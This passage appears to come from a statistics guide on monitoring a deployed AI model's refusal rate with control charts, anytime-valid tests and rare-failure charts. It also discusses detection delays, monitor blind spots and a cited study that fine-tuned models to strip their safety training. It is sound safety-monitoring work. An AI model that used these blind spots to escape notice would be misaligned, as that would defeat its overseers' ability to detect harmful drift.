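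Anytime-valid tests do not need the fixed period and need not assume a normal distribution. Many of them work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied each day by a factor that averages at most 1 if the claim is true. The test signals a change if the stake reaches 20. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance of this ever happening when nothing has changed is at most 1 in 20.

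For the worked example, a suitable factor is the number of harmful requests answered that day divided by the baseline average of 10.5. The model answered 13 on the first new day, so the stake grew to 1.24. After all eight days it was 5.0, and at the same pace it would reach 20 on day 15. This is slower than the EWMA and CUSUM charts, which signalled on day 6, but the test requires no estimate of sigma and no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It assumes only that, if there has been no shift, the expected count each day is 10.5 regardless of the counts on earlier days.

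The delay is longer if the change comes late. While the model is unchanged, ordinary variation slowly shrinks the stake, typically to about half a percent of its starting value after a year. A one-sigma drop would then take about eight weeks to detect instead of three. One remedy is to divide the stake among many possible starting days, so that some of it has not yet been bet when the change comes. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, prove that with suitable shares the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. By their formula for readings with normal-like tails, doubling the stable period before a one-sigma drop adds two or three days to the delay.

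A bigger problem is that the company doesn't know the baseline average exactly. If the true average were 10.9 answers a day instead of 10.5, which is a typical error after twenty readings, the stake would tend to grow even though nothing had changed. It would reach 20 in about four months, and the 5 percent guarantee would no longer hold. Saha and Ramdas avoid this by testing the readings against every possible constant level and signalling only if all of them fit badly. Their method needs enough readings from before the change, because a model that had always refused 93.5 percent would look stable.

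Tests of this kind have an infinite average delay because there is some probability, perhaps tiny, that they never signal after a real change. A few readings at the old level could always be due to chance. Saha and Ramdas therefore state delays that hold with high probability. They also give a version that guarantees only an ARL, as the earlier *E-detectors* (2022) did. If the guaranteed ARL is A days, the chance of a false alarm within the first m days is at most m/A, so a 5 percent limit for one year requires an ARL of 7,300 days.

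Another way to handle an unknown baseline is to keep the old model and test it alongside the new one. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, sent the same prompts to both and scored each reply for toxicity. A small neural network trained on earlier replies set the test's bets on later ones. The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each during the process. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for the more heavily altered ones. When the researchers compared each original with itself, false alarms stayed below 5 percent. They can also set a tolerance so that small changes don't count. An outside auditor can use the method only if the provider keeps the certified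 version available, and customers who use an undated model name can't count on that.

*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the software library glide, illustrates how long the delay can be. It simulates an assistant that makes things up in 28 percent of conversations, with an alarm threshold of 30 percent. Over 50 weeks without any change, computing a new confidence interval each week gave four false alarms, while the anytime-valid monitor gave none. In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15. The monitor signalled in week 38, when the true rate was about 55 percent, a delay of five months that a safety team could hardly accept. The monitor was this slow even with settings that allowed a 30 percent chance of a false alarm. Part of the reason is that it averages over all the weeks since the start, including the good ones. The tutorial presents a single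 simulated series for each case, so the numbers are only an illustration.

More elaborate sequential tests don't always beat a simple threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared the two within single answers and conversations, using a second model to score the text for safety or correctness as it appeared. The simple threshold signalled earlier on both mathematical errors and harmful replies, although a sequential test caught more of the harmful conversations in one set. One sequential test also exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate in some mathematical experiments. Problems within a single conversation may be large and sudden, and the individuals chart also detects such shifts well, so the result is weak evidence about how the methods compare on a slow decline over weeks.

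For daily refusal rates, the 5 percent guarantee is most useful when a single alarm has serious consequences, such as the withdrawal of a certificate. An EWMA or CUSUM chart is better for an engineer who only has to reread some answers after an alarm. It gives a false alarm every year or two and detects a one-sigma drop in about ten days.

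## Readings that are skewed, bounded or mostly zero

Most of the false-alarm rates and detection times given so far assume that readings follow a normal distribution, which is symmetric and has no upper or lower bound. A refusal rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so when it is close to that it has more room to fall than to rise. Its distribution then tends to be skewed, with a short tail above the mean and a long tail below it, on the side that matters most for safety.

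How skewed the readings are depends on the borderline requests. Quite different mixes of requests could produce the worked example's mean of 94.75 percent and sigma of about 0.89 points. The model might always answer 4 of the 200 harmful requests and answer each of 13 others half the time, as assumed earlier. Or it might always answer 7 and answer each of 35 others one time in ten. Either way, the individuals chart signals when the model answers 16 or more requests, or 5 or fewer.

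| | 13 requests answered half the time | 35 requests answered one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean refusal rate | 94.75% | 94.75% |
| Sigma | 0.90 points | 0.89 points |
| Daily chance of a reading below the lower limit | 0.17% | 0.63% |
| Daily chance of a reading above the upper limit | 0.17% | none |
| Mean days to a false alarm | 293 | 159 |

With the 35 rarely answered requests, false alarms are nearly twice as frequent, and every one makes the model look less safe than before. No reading can reach the upper limit of 97.41 percent, because the refusal rate would be only 96.5 percent even if the model refused all 35. If an update made the model refuse all 35 every day, no reading would cross a limit, but the run-of-eight rule would catch the change. Catching it matters because such an update may also have made the model refuse harmless requests.

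*Symmetric X Charts* (Chen, Goldsman and colleagues, 2014) proves that bounded readings can cause this problem on both sides at once. If the baseline overestimates sigma, both limits can lie beyond any possible reading. The ARL is then infinite, and the chart cannot signal even when the model changes.

### Wheeler's case for three-sigma limits

Wheeler thinks practitioners worry far too much about skewed, bounded or mostly zero readings. In *The Normality Myth*, Wheeler (2019) dates the belief that control charts need normal data to 1935 and credits Shewhart with exposing it as a myth in 1938. In a 2015 column for Quality Digest, Wheeler explains that a statistician would usually start from a known distribution, choose a false-alarm rate and calculate the limits that produce it. Shewhart thought that people rarely know the distribution in enough detail, so he fixed the limits and let the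 false-alarm rate vary.

According to Wheeler's column, about 0.3 percent of normally distributed readings fall outside three-sigma limits, compared with about 1.8 percent of readings from an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed. Wheeler adds that no mound-shaped distribution can have more than 1.9 percent outside, but this bound is slightly too low. If 5 percent of otherwise normally distributed readings had ten times the usual standard deviation, perhaps because of an unreliable judge, 2.3 percent of all readings would fall outside. Schoonhoven and Does (2010) give a safer bound of 5 percent for strongly single-peaked distributions. Three-sigma limits still contain nearly all the readings from a stable process of almost any realistic shape, which is Wheeler's main point.

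In the 2026 column, Wheeler tested this with a bead board, on which beads drop from a funnel through rows of pins into numbered slots. He blocked the board so that no bead could land below slot 8, which skewed the distribution. He made ten charts, computing the limits for each from 25 beads, and only one of the 250 beads fell outside its chart's limits. When he moved the funnel by two sigma and dropped ten more beads for each chart, all ten charts signalled.

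Wheeler found one false alarm in 250 beads, but the true rate could be as high as 2.2 percent, and he used the same beads to set the limits. The limits also contained at least 99.4 percent of 1,041 other beads, which is better evidence and implies no more than about one false alarm in 170 readings. However, he moved the funnel only towards the long tail, where a shift is easiest to detect.

### The case against them

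In 1999, Borror, Montgomery and Runger showed that non-normal readings badly degrade the ARL of an individuals chart, and that an EWMA chart can be designed to be much less affected. Human, Kritzinger and Chakraborti later simulated the same EWMA designs with more distributions in *Robustness of the EWMA control chart for individual observations*. The table gives the mean number of readings to a false alarm when the analyst knows the true mean and sigma. The figures for the individuals chart are calculated from the distributions' formulas, and those for the EWMA charts come from the simulations.

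| Distribution of the readings | Individuals chart | EWMA, weight 0.05 | EWMA, weight 0.1 | EWMA, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 370 | 372 | 371 | 371 |
| Gamma, shape 4 (moderately skewed) | 97 | 373 | 342 | 260 |
| Gamma, shape 2 | 71 | 373 | 315 | 208 |
| Exponential (strongly skewed) | 55 | 370 | 274 | 162 |
| Gamma, shape 0.5 (more skewed still) | 45 | 357 | 229 | 131 |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom (symmetric, heavy tails) | 76 | 345 | 275 | 189 |
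| Uniform (bounded, no tails) | never | 385 | 450 | 821 |
| Normal, but 5% of readings have five times the spread | 54 | 281 | 183 | 110 |

Even moderate skew cuts the individuals chart's average run length (ARL) to about a quarter of its value for normal readings. SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL*, a help page for a statistics add-in, gives an ARL of 55 readings for the exponential distribution and calls this "very poor performance".

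In practice the limits come from moving ranges, which makes the exponential case worse. For exponential readings with a mean of 1, sigma is also 1. The difference between two such readings, ignoring its sign, is again exponential with a mean of 1, so the average moving range is 1.00 sigma instead of the 1.128 sigma that the usual multiplier assumes. The upper limit is therefore at 1 + 2.66 = 3.66, and the chance of a reading above it is

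e^(−3.66) = 2.6 percent.

A normal reading exceeds its upper limit 0.135 percent of the time. Wheeler can fairly say that the limits still contain more than 97 percent of exponential readings, but his critics are also right that the chart gives a false alarm every 39 readings. A reader of *The Normality Myth* simulated 10,000 exponential values and found 2.45 percent above the limit. When the limits were calculated from the median moving range, supposedly the robust choice, 3.88 percent were above.

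Setting the upper limit from moving ranges causes more false alarms but detects changes faster, at least when the mean increases. To get a false alarm only every 370 readings, the upper limit would have to be 4.9 sigma above the mean. The chart would then take 19 readings on average to detect a doubling of the mean, compared with 6 when the limit comes from moving ranges. The dispute is therefore about how much trouble false alarms cause and how often real changes occur.

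Wheeler argues that a point outside the limits is far more likely to be real than false. On the bead board, 23 of the 24 points outside were real, but the process had shifted for 100 of the 350 readings. If a model changed only once a year and its daily readings were exponentially distributed, the chart would give about nine false alarms for each real change. Wheeler considers stable processes rare, and if providers alter their models every few weeks, there would be far fewer false alarms per real change. A team can find out how often alarms are real for its own model by recording how many of its investigations find a cause.

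Levinson (2011), in *When the Bell Curve Doesn't Fit, Part 1*, warns that factory workers come to see control charts as a waste of time after fruitless searches. Another of Wheeler's readers gave the example of microbe counts in rooms where drugs are made. These counts are naturally skewed, and the rules require staff to investigate and document every point outside the limits. A safety team under a similar obligation would have good reason to want wider limits.

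When readings are exponentially distributed, false alarms lie one sigma beyond the limit on average, and more than a third lie further out. This makes them harder to recognise than the false alarms Wheeler describes, which tend to be isolated points just outside the limit.

The critics have a stronger case about detecting shifts on the short-tail side. Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that when readings are strongly skewed, symmetric limits detect these shifts poorly and may leave no usable limit on that side. With exponential readings, the lower limit is negative, so no reading can fall below it. If the mean halves, the average wait for a signal grows from 39 readings to about 1,500.

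A refusal rate near 100 percent has its short tail at the top, and a harmful-answer rate near zero has it at the bottom. In both cases, the chart misses changes that look like improvements and gives too many alarms about deterioration. For a safety metric, this is usually better than the reverse.

Zwetsloot and colleagues agree that it is inappropriate to assume a normal distribution at the baseline stage, because nobody yet knows whether the process is stable. They want limits based on the actual distribution only for monitoring, once the baseline has passed its checks. Woodall, answering readers' questions in JMP's *On 100 years of the Shewhart control chart*, adds that the effect of non-normal data on false alarms depends on how far the data are from normal and on the sample size.

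### When most runs have no failures

Suppose the company also tests the model with 200 requests about a more serious harm, such as making a biological weapon, and the model answers one every five runs on average, or 0.2 failures per run. If many requests each have a small chance of failing, the number of failures in a run follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here 0.45. Three-sigma limits would be −1.14 and 1.54. The lower limit is meaningless because a count can't be negative, and two failures in one run are enough to signal.

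An unchanged model has no failures in 81.9 percent of runs, one in 16.4 percent, and two or more in 1.75 percent. The chart therefore gives a false alarm about every 57 runs. Raising the limit slightly makes no difference until the chart requires three failures, which changes everything at once:

| Failures needed for a signal | Mean runs to a false alarm | To detect a doubled failure rate | To detect a tripled failure rate |
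|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 871 | 126 | 43 |

No limit on single runs gives anything in between. For a harm this serious, reading two answers every couple of months is little work, and the team will probably want to read every failure anyway.

Limits from moving ranges are much less reliable here. Each failure adds at most 2 to the sum of the moving ranges. With three failures in a baseline of 20 runs, the average moving range is at most 6/19, or 0.32, and the upper limit is at most 0.15 + 2.66 × 0.32 = 0.99. A single failure would then be a signal. About 43 percent of 20-run baselines contain three failures or fewer, and with such a baseline the company would get a false alarm every five or six runs. If the baseline contains no failures, both limits are zero.

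The Poisson formula avoids this problem but still requires an accurate average. Four failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true average from about 0.05 to 0.5 per run. To estimate the average with a standard error of 20 percent, the company needs about 25 failures, which would take about 125 runs at the observed rate.

A fixed test may also break the Poisson assumption. If all the failures come from one request that the model answers one time in five, an unchanged model cannot fail twice in a run. A second failure would then be strong evidence of a change, even though the average is the same 0.2. Checking which requests failed therefore helps in interpreting a count of two.

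### Counting the requests between failures

When failures are rare, Woodall suggests charts based on the geometric distribution, which describes the number of trials until the next failure. At an average of 0.2 failures per 200 daily requests, the average gap is 1,000 requests, or five days. The gaps vary over a wide range, so the steps between possible values are negligible, but the chart gains a point only when the model fails.

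Ordinary three-sigma limits on these gaps cannot detect that a model is getting worse. A deteriorating model fails more often, so the gaps get shorter and move into the short tail of the distribution. The lower limit would be about −2,000 requests, and no gap can be negative. The upper limit would be about 4,000 requests, so the chart could signal only that the model had gone twenty days without a failure.

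A lower limit calculated directly from the geometric distribution can detect a rise in the failure rate, but slowly. For about one false alarm a year, the company should treat a gap of 13 requests or fewer as a signal. A tripled failure rate would then take about six weeks to detect, because even a much worse model rarely fails twice so close together.

Measuring how many requests it takes to collect several failures works better than waiting for three failures in a single run. The company could count failures in separate blocks of five and signal when a block takes fewer than about 2,150 requests, compared with 5,000 on average. False alarms would still come about once a year, but the chart would detect a tripled failure rate in 11 days on average and a doubled one in 29.

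All these figures assume that every request is equally likely to fail. If a fixed test used the same order each day, the gaps would partly reflect where the borderline requests are in the list. Shuffling the requests before each run removes most of this pattern.

### Transforming the readings

A transformation replaces each reading with a function of it, such as its square root, to bring the distribution closer to normal. One remedy SigmaXL suggests for strongly skewed readings is the Box-Cox transformation, which uses the power that makes the data look most normal. Woodall says such transformations are often ill-advised, especially in the baseline stage.

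The main danger is that the transformation adapts to the readings the chart should flag. If the judge malfunctioned on one baseline day, the fitted power may pull that day's reading towards the others. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite work showing that transformations can mask informative outliers in this way. One of Wheeler's readers tried transformations on strongly skewed data and found that they tended to remove false alarms but also hid real ones.

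Even the right transformation can leave a chart nearly unable to detect changes in one direction. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Santiago and Smith, who found that a widely recommended power transformation of exponential data made decreases in the mean exceptionally hard to detect. For example, raising each gap between failures to the power 1/3.6, a common choice, makes the distribution look close to normal. But the lower three-sigma limit, converted back to the original scale, is 0.06 requests. The shortest possible gap is one request, so the chart could never signal that the model was failing more often.

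Transforming counts of failures per run can't help much, because four out of five readings are zero and any transformation gives every zero the same value.

### Limits from the distribution itself

Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend percentile limits for monitoring readings that are clearly not normally distributed. The lower limit is the value that 0.135 percent of readings fall below, and the upper limit is the value that 0.135 percent exceed, which matches the usual false-alarm rate. Estimating these values directly from past data takes a very long baseline, because only one in 740 daily readings, or about two years of data, is expected to fall below the lower limit.

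The usual shortcut is to fit a distribution to a shorter baseline. In the 2015 column, Wheeler objects that the fitted shape depends mostly on the few most extreme readings. He generated 10,000 sets of 25 normally distributed values and picked the most extreme set, whose largest value was 3.81 sigma above the true mean. The curve he fitted to this set was so skewed that three of the 25 values were impossible under it. The shape changed each time he moved just the largest value closer to the mean.

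Choosing the worst of 10,000 sets exaggerates the problem, but 25 readings do give very little information about the tails. In a note added to the column, Wheeler conceded that he had somewhat overstated his case, because the mean and standard deviation determine the shape of some families of distributions. That helps only someone with a good reason to choose such a family. He also accepted that percentile limits may work as well as three-sigma limits when there are hundreds or thousands of readings from a stable process.

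A team that tests refusals can avoid much of this argument because it has a label for every request on every day. If it finds that the model answers each of 35 requests about one time in ten and always answers 7 others, it can calculate the distribution of the daily reading from these probabilities without fitting a curve. A chart that signals at 16 or more answered requests would then give a false alarm every 159 days on average, and one that signals at 17 or more would give one every 574 days.

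Signaling at 17 instead of 16 also slows detection. If the model began to answer the 35 requests twice as often, the refusal rate would fall to 93 percent. The chart would take 6.9 days on average to detect this at 17, compared with 3.9 days at 16. Many teams would reasonably stay at 16. The calculation treats the requests as independent and ignores any differences between days, so the real distribution may be wider.

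### An EWMA chart with a small weight

In the table of distributions, an EWMA chart with a weight of 0.05 keeps almost the same false-alarm rate when readings are skewed. Its limits are 2.492 standard deviations of the weighted average from the centre line. The weighted average varies as little as the mean of 39 separate readings, and averaging that many removes most of the skew. Stoumbos and Reynolds also found EWMA charts more robust than individuals charts, in *Robustness to non-normality and autocorrelation of individuals control charts* (2000).

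An EWMA chart tolerates skewed readings only if its weight is small. The chart in the worked example has a weight of 0.2, so its average varies as much as the mean of only nine readings. In the simulations, exponential readings cut the ARL of a chart with this weight from 371 to 162.

Human and colleagues tested the claim of robustness and found that it can fail when there are outliers. When 5 percent of readings had ten times the usual spread, the ARL fell to 221 even with a weight of 0.05. It was about 74 when the limits were estimated from the moving ranges of 50 such readings. A judge that occasionally malfunctions could produce data like this, and the remedy is to fix the judge.

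Their results for a distribution with two equal peaks are harder to believe. They report an ARL of more than 5,000 with a weight of 0.05, compared with 385 for the uniform distribution. Averaging this heavily should make the two cases behave almost identically, since both distributions are symmetric and have similarly light tails. A simulation error seems more likely than a real difference.

A chart with such a small weight can be slow to react to a sudden collapse. If the average is at its upper limit when the model changes, a single reading would have to be more than 15 sigma below the mean to bring the average down to its lower limit. In the worked example, that is a fall of about 14 points in the refusal rate. This is another reason to keep an individuals chart alongside this one, with a wider limit on the long-tail side if false alarms become a burden.

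The same EWMA chart also suits rare failures. With an average of 0.2 failures per run, its upper limit is 0.38. If the failure rate tripled, the weighted average would pass this limit after about 12 runs, ignoring noise. Charting blocks of five failures takes a similar time, 11 days, but the EWMA chart gives the team a new point every day.

### Larger tests

Averaging over more requests within a run also brings the readings closer to normal, but the number of requests needed varies enormously. In *The performance of X̄ control charts for large non-normally distributed datasets*, Huberts, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2018) charted averages of skewed measurements as if they were single normal readings. They adjusted the limits for the length of the baseline so that normal data would give an ARL of 370. The table shows the ARL with a baseline of 200 averages.

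| Measurements in each average | Moderately skewed (chi-squared, 5 degrees of freedom) | Very skewed (lognormal) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 167 | 63 |
| 30 | 301 | 90 |
| 100 | 347 | 133 |
| 1,000 | 369 | 287 |

Huberts and colleagues conclude that 100 measurements are enough when the departure from normality is moderate, but that even 1,000 are too few for the lognormal distribution. This applies to tests in which the judge scores how harmful each answer is. If nearly all answers score zero and a few score very high, the daily average may stay skewed even with a thousand requests.

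For counts of rare failures, the number of requests matters less than the number of failures expected. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and 2 for an exponential one. For a Poisson count, it is one divided by the square root of the mean, so a run of 200 requests with an average of 0.2 failures has a skewness of 2.2. Increasing the run to 1,000 requests would raise the average to one failure and reduce the skewness to 1. The chart would then signal at five failures, with a false alarm every 273 runs on average, and would detect a tripled failure rate in an average of 5.4 runs. It would give fewer false alarms and detect the increase in fewer runs than a chart that signals at two failures in 200 requests, but each run would need five times as many requests. A lower limit above zero would require an average of more than nine failures per run, or over 9,000 requests a day.

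The company can also get more failures per run by using harder requests instead of more requests. If the model wrongly answers 5 percent of them, a run of 200 requests produces about ten failures, and the readings are close enough to normal for an ordinary chart. The company would then notice sooner if the model's refusals weakened in general, though it could still miss a change that affects only the rare failures on the original test.

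## False signals on the moving-range chart

Moving ranges are neither independent nor close to normal, even when the readings are both. Each reading is used in two moving ranges, so neighbouring ranges tend to be large or small together. In the worked example, where sigma is 0.89 points, the moving ranges on either side of a reading average 0.7 points if the reading equals the mean and 1.8 points if it is two sigma from the mean.

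### The correlation between neighbours

The size of this effect follows from the signed differences between consecutive readings. The change from yesterday to today and the change from today to tomorrow both include today's reading, with opposite signs. If the readings are independent with variance sigma², the two differences have a covariance of −sigma² and a variance of 2 sigma² each, so their correlation is −1/2.

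Dropping the signs changes the correlation. For two normal quantities with mean zero, standard deviation s and correlation ρ, the average product of their absolute values is

(2s²/π) × [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ arcsin ρ].

With s² = 2 sigma² and ρ = −1/2, this comes to 1.436 sigma². Subtracting the square of the average moving range, 1.273 sigma², leaves a covariance of 0.163 sigma². The variance of a moving range is 0.727 sigma², so

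correlation between neighbouring moving ranges = 0.163/0.727 = 0.224.

*More About the Math of the Process Behavior Chart* (Michel Baudin's blog, 2019) gives the same figure from 100,000 simulated values. The correlation is positive because an extreme reading produces two large differences of opposite sign, and the moving range ignores the sign. Moving ranges two or more days apart share no reading, so their correlation is zero.

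The correlation of 0.224 between consecutive moving ranges is too weak to see in a scatterplot, as Baudin notes, but it matters more among the largest values. When readings are normally distributed, 0.9 percent of all moving ranges exceed the chart's upper limit, but the figure rises to about 10 percent on the day after a range has exceeded it.

### One bad day and a lasting drop

Suppose the refusal rate falls by 4 points on day 22 of the worked example. The judge may have malfunctioned that morning and worked again the next day, or the provider may have changed the model, in which case the drop lasts.

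| Day | Refusal rate, one bad day (%) | Moving range | Refusal rate, lasting drop (%) | Moving range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 95.0 | 1.5 | 95.0 | 1.5 |
| 22 | 90.5 | 4.5 | 90.5 | 4.5 |
| 23 | 94.5 | 4.0 | 90.5 | 0.0 |
| 24 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 91.0 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 94.0 | 1.0 | 90.0 | 1.0 |

The upper limit for moving ranges is 3.27, so the bad day produces two signals and the lasting drop only one. From day 23, the changed model's moving-range chart looks normal, although the model is answering nearly twice as many harmful requests as before. The individuals chart, whose lower limit is 92.09, signals once for the bad day and four times for the lasting drop, so it reflects their relative importance much better.

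A moving-range chart has only one real chance to detect a lasting drop in the mean. If the mean falls by two sigma, the first moving range that spans the drop has a 12 percent chance of exceeding the limit, and each later range has only the usual 0.9 percent chance. The individuals chart has a 16 percent chance of signaling each day for as long as the drop lasts.

### Why run rules fail here

Many programs can apply the run-of-eight rule to both the individuals chart and the moving-range chart. On the individuals chart, any given eight consecutive readings have a 0.4 percent chance of all falling below the centre line. Moving ranges are skewed, with many small values and a few large ones, so 57.5 percent of them lie below their mean, which is the centre line of their chart. If they were independent, the chance of eight in a row below the line would be 0.575⁸, or 1.2 percent. The correlation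 between neighbouring ranges roughly doubles this, to 2.5 percent.

An unchanged model will produce a run of eight points below the centre line about every 110 days on the moving-range chart, compared with every 510 days on the individuals chart. The team would probably conclude that the model had become more consistent, and would be unlikely to check because the news is good.

Rounding adds another problem on the 200-request test. If 13 coin-flip requests cause all the variation, 44 percent of moving ranges are 0 or 0.5 and another 23 percent are exactly 1.0. Moving the centre line from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore raises the share of ranges below it from 44 to 67 percent. Twenty baseline readings are too few to show which side of 1.0 the centre line should be on, so the run rule's false-alarm rate depends largely on chance variation in the baseline.

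SAS's *Interpreting Charts for Individual Measurements and Moving Ranges* cites a textbook warning by Douglas Montgomery that the correlation between successive moving ranges can induce runs or cycles on the chart. Lloyd Nelson recommended in 1982 against plotting moving ranges at all. According to Baudin, Wheeler, the best-known advocate of the paired charts, also accepts that the correlation rules out interpreting runs on the moving-range chart.

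Baudin suggests plotting only every other moving range, so that no two points share a reading. He considers a run on that chart as meaningful as one on the individuals chart. This isn't quite right, because the ranges are still skewed, with 57.5 percent below the mean. Using the median as the centre line would fix this imbalance. The larger problem is that half of all lasting drops would fall between two plotted pairs of readings and never appear on the chart.

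His other suggestion is to predict each moving range from the one before and signal when it exceeds the prediction by too much. In his simulations, this gave fewer false alarms than the ordinary limit and caught large increases in sigma just as fast, but it was slower to catch increases of less than about 60 percent. He averaged only ten simulated series for each case, so the 60 percent figure is uncertain. The chart also no longer has a fixed limit line, which makes it harder to read.

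### False alarms from the upper limit

Even without run rules, the upper limit on the moving-range chart gives too many false alarms. The limit is 3.686 sigma, which is only 2.61 times the standard deviation of the difference between two readings. A normally distributed difference exceeds that limit in either direction 0.915 percent of the time, or once in 109 readings. This is more often than the individuals chart's one in 370 because the moving range has a longer upper tail.

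False alarms on the moving-range chart tend to come in pairs, so the average wait for the first is slightly longer than the false-alarm rate implies, about 121 readings. Skewed readings raise that rate. When readings are exponentially distributed, one moving range in 26 exceeds the limit. Chou, Chen and Liu (2014), in *A Simulation Study on the Average Run Length*, found that positive skew shortens the time the chart takes to signal a real change. The benefit is doubtful because the chart also signals sooner when nothing has changed.

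Calculating the ARL of the two charts together takes more work, because the chance of a signal tomorrow depends on today's reading. Stephen Crowder solved the problem in 1987. Let the limits on readings be M sigma from the mean and the limit on moving ranges be R sigma. If today's reading is u, the expected number of further readings until a signal is

L(u) = 1 + ∫ L(y) f(y) dy,

where f is the distribution of a reading. The integral covers the values y that give no signal, meaning those within M sigma of the mean and within R sigma of u. Crowder replaced the integral with a sum over a grid of values and solved the resulting equations.

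*Comparison of Individual and Moving Range Chart Combinations to Individual Charts* (Rahardja, 2014) lists an ARL of 100 for this method with M = 3.00 and R = 3.67, which are almost exactly the conventional limits. A company using both charts would get 3.6 false alarms a year from an unchanged model, compared with one from the individuals chart alone.

Marks and Krehbiel (2009), in *Design And Application Of Individuals And Moving Range Control Charts*, cite Montgomery for an average run length (ARL) of about 200. That figure can't be right for normal readings and conventional limits, because the moving-range chart alone signals sooner. Their own table of designs gives an ARL of 100. An ARL of 200 requires a limit of about 4.14 sigma on the moving ranges. The statistician Sven Knoth complains in R Documentation's *imr.arl*, a help page for software that does these calculations, that standards,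 commercial programs and training manuals give "completely wrong upper limits" for this chart.

### Whether the second chart helps

A chart that signals more often also detects changes sooner, so a fair comparison gives both options the same false-alarm rate. Marks and Krehbiel simulated 8,000 series for each case. With limits at 2.576 sigma instead of 3, the individuals chart alone has an average run length (ARL) of 100 readings before a false alarm.

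| Chart | No change | Mean falls by one sigma | Sigma grows by half | Sigma doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional pair | 100 | 36 | 11.1 | 4.5 |
| Individuals chart alone, limits at 2.576 sigma | 100 | 17 | 11.5 | 5.0 |

The pair of charts detects an increase in spread about half a day sooner but takes more than twice as long to detect a one-sigma drop, which makes it a poor choice for monitoring a refusal rate. A team that can tolerate 3.6 false alarms a year would do better to narrow the limits on the readings. In the worked test, that means investigating when the model answers 15 harmful requests rather than waiting for 16.

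An individuals chart alone detects an increase in spread almost as quickly as it does when paired with a moving-range chart, because readings with a larger spread also cross its limits more often. In *Design Strategies for Individual and Moving Range Control Charts*, Rigdon, Cruthis and Champ tested a pair with limits at 2.992 and 4.139 sigma and an ARL of 200. The pair took an average of 39 readings to detect a 25 percent increase in sigma, while an individuals chart with the same ARL takes 40.

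Different limits can't rescue the pair. Rahardja compared several designs that all have an ARL of about 370:

| Limits on readings (sigma) | Limit on moving ranges (sigma) | Mean falls by one sigma | Sigma grows by half | Sigma doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | none | 43.9 | 21.9 | 7.5 |
| 3.1 | 4.57 | 54.9 | 20.6 | 7.2 |
| 3.2 | 4.40 | 68.4 | 20.7 | 7.3 |
| 3.4 | 4.29 | 105.5 | 21.8 | 7.7 |
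| 3.8 or more | 4.23 | 231.5 | 24.0 | 8.5 |

The last row shows that choosing the tightest limit on moving ranges is a mistake, even for someone mainly concerned about spread. The limits on the readings then have to be so wide that they hardly help detect changes. Marks and Krehbiel also found this choice to be a mistake, contrary to Crowder's earlier advice.

Trip and Wieringa (2003), in *Individuals charts and additional tests for changes in spread*, chose the best limits for the paired individuals and moving-range charts separately for each kind of change. Even so, adding the moving-range chart cut the time to detect a 25 percent increase in sigma only from 61 readings to 57, and the limits that achieved this made a one-sigma shift in the mean take 33 percent longer to detect.

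Their study began at a Philips diode factory, where an auditor had pressed for more rules. They considered a substitute that needs no second chart. It signals whenever two successive readings fall more than two sigma from the mean on opposite sides, as 92.5 followed by 97.0 would in the worked example. Adding this rule to the factory's others cut the ARL from 151 to 135. The new rule accounted for 11.4 percent of signals when nothing had changed and 13.1 percent when sigma had grown by a quarter. The factory left it out because a signal from it was almost no evidence of a change in spread.

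### The case for keeping it

Not everyone accepts these results. Roes, Does and Schurink (1993) calculated how often the moving-range chart signals when the individuals chart doesn't, found that this was rare, and advised against using the moving-range chart. Wieringa agreed with the advice but not the argument, since a low signal rate may only mean that the limit is too wide. Adke and Hong (1997) did a similar calculation but favoured the chart. They got higher probabilities because they assumed that the process had already changed before the latest pair of readings, while Roes and colleagues assumed that only the last reading was affected. Neither calculation compares the charts at equal false-alarm rates, and I-MR designs look much less attractive in the studies that do.

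In *A Note on Individual and Moving Range Control Charts*, Amin and Ethridge (1998) defend using the two charts together for a different reason. According to Trip and Wieringa, Amin and Ethridge argue that the individuals chart alone can't directly distinguish a change in the mean from a change in spread, but offer no data showing that the two charts together can. A sudden drop in the mean also produces a large moving range. If the mean falls by three sigma with no change in spread, the moving-range chart signals on the first day 31 percent of the time.

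The readings after the signal usually make it clearer whether the spread or the mean changed. In a made-up series of weekly sales, Marks and Krehbiel roughly doubled the spread after week 10 and kept the average at 25. On the individuals chart, the week 13 reading was above the upper limit and the week 18 reading was below the lower limit. Signals on both sides suggest a larger spread, because a lower mean would produce signals almost entirely below the lower limit.

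The better argument for the moving-range chart is that the limits for individual readings come from the moving ranges, so one wrong number in the baseline can make those limits too wide. A column in Quality Digest describes a trainer who overlooks this and tells a class not to worry about an excessive moving range because all the readings are inside their limits. Ward (2004), in *Quality 101*, warns that using the individuals chart alone can lose part of the analysis.

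In the worked example, suppose the judge had made a few errors on day 10, so that the baseline reading was 91.5 instead of 95.0. The average moving range would rise from 1.00 to 1.26, and the limits on the readings would widen to 91.2 and 97.9, so the faulty reading would fall inside them. However, the next moving range would be 5.0, above its limit of 4.13. Recalculating without that range would raise the lower limit on the readings to 91.8, and the faulty reading would become a signal.

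Even with no fault, about one in seven baselines of twenty readings would contain a moving range above an exact limit, so a large range is a reason to check those two days but doesn't prove a fault. Checking two days' answers takes little effort and is worth doing before fixing limits that will last for months. A program can also do the screening without showing anyone the moving-range chart. *Screened I Chart* recommends this because moving-range charts rarely help non-technical users and may confuse them. SAS gives Nelson's cut-off for the screening as 3.5 times the average moving range, slightly higher than the 3.267 in qicharts2.

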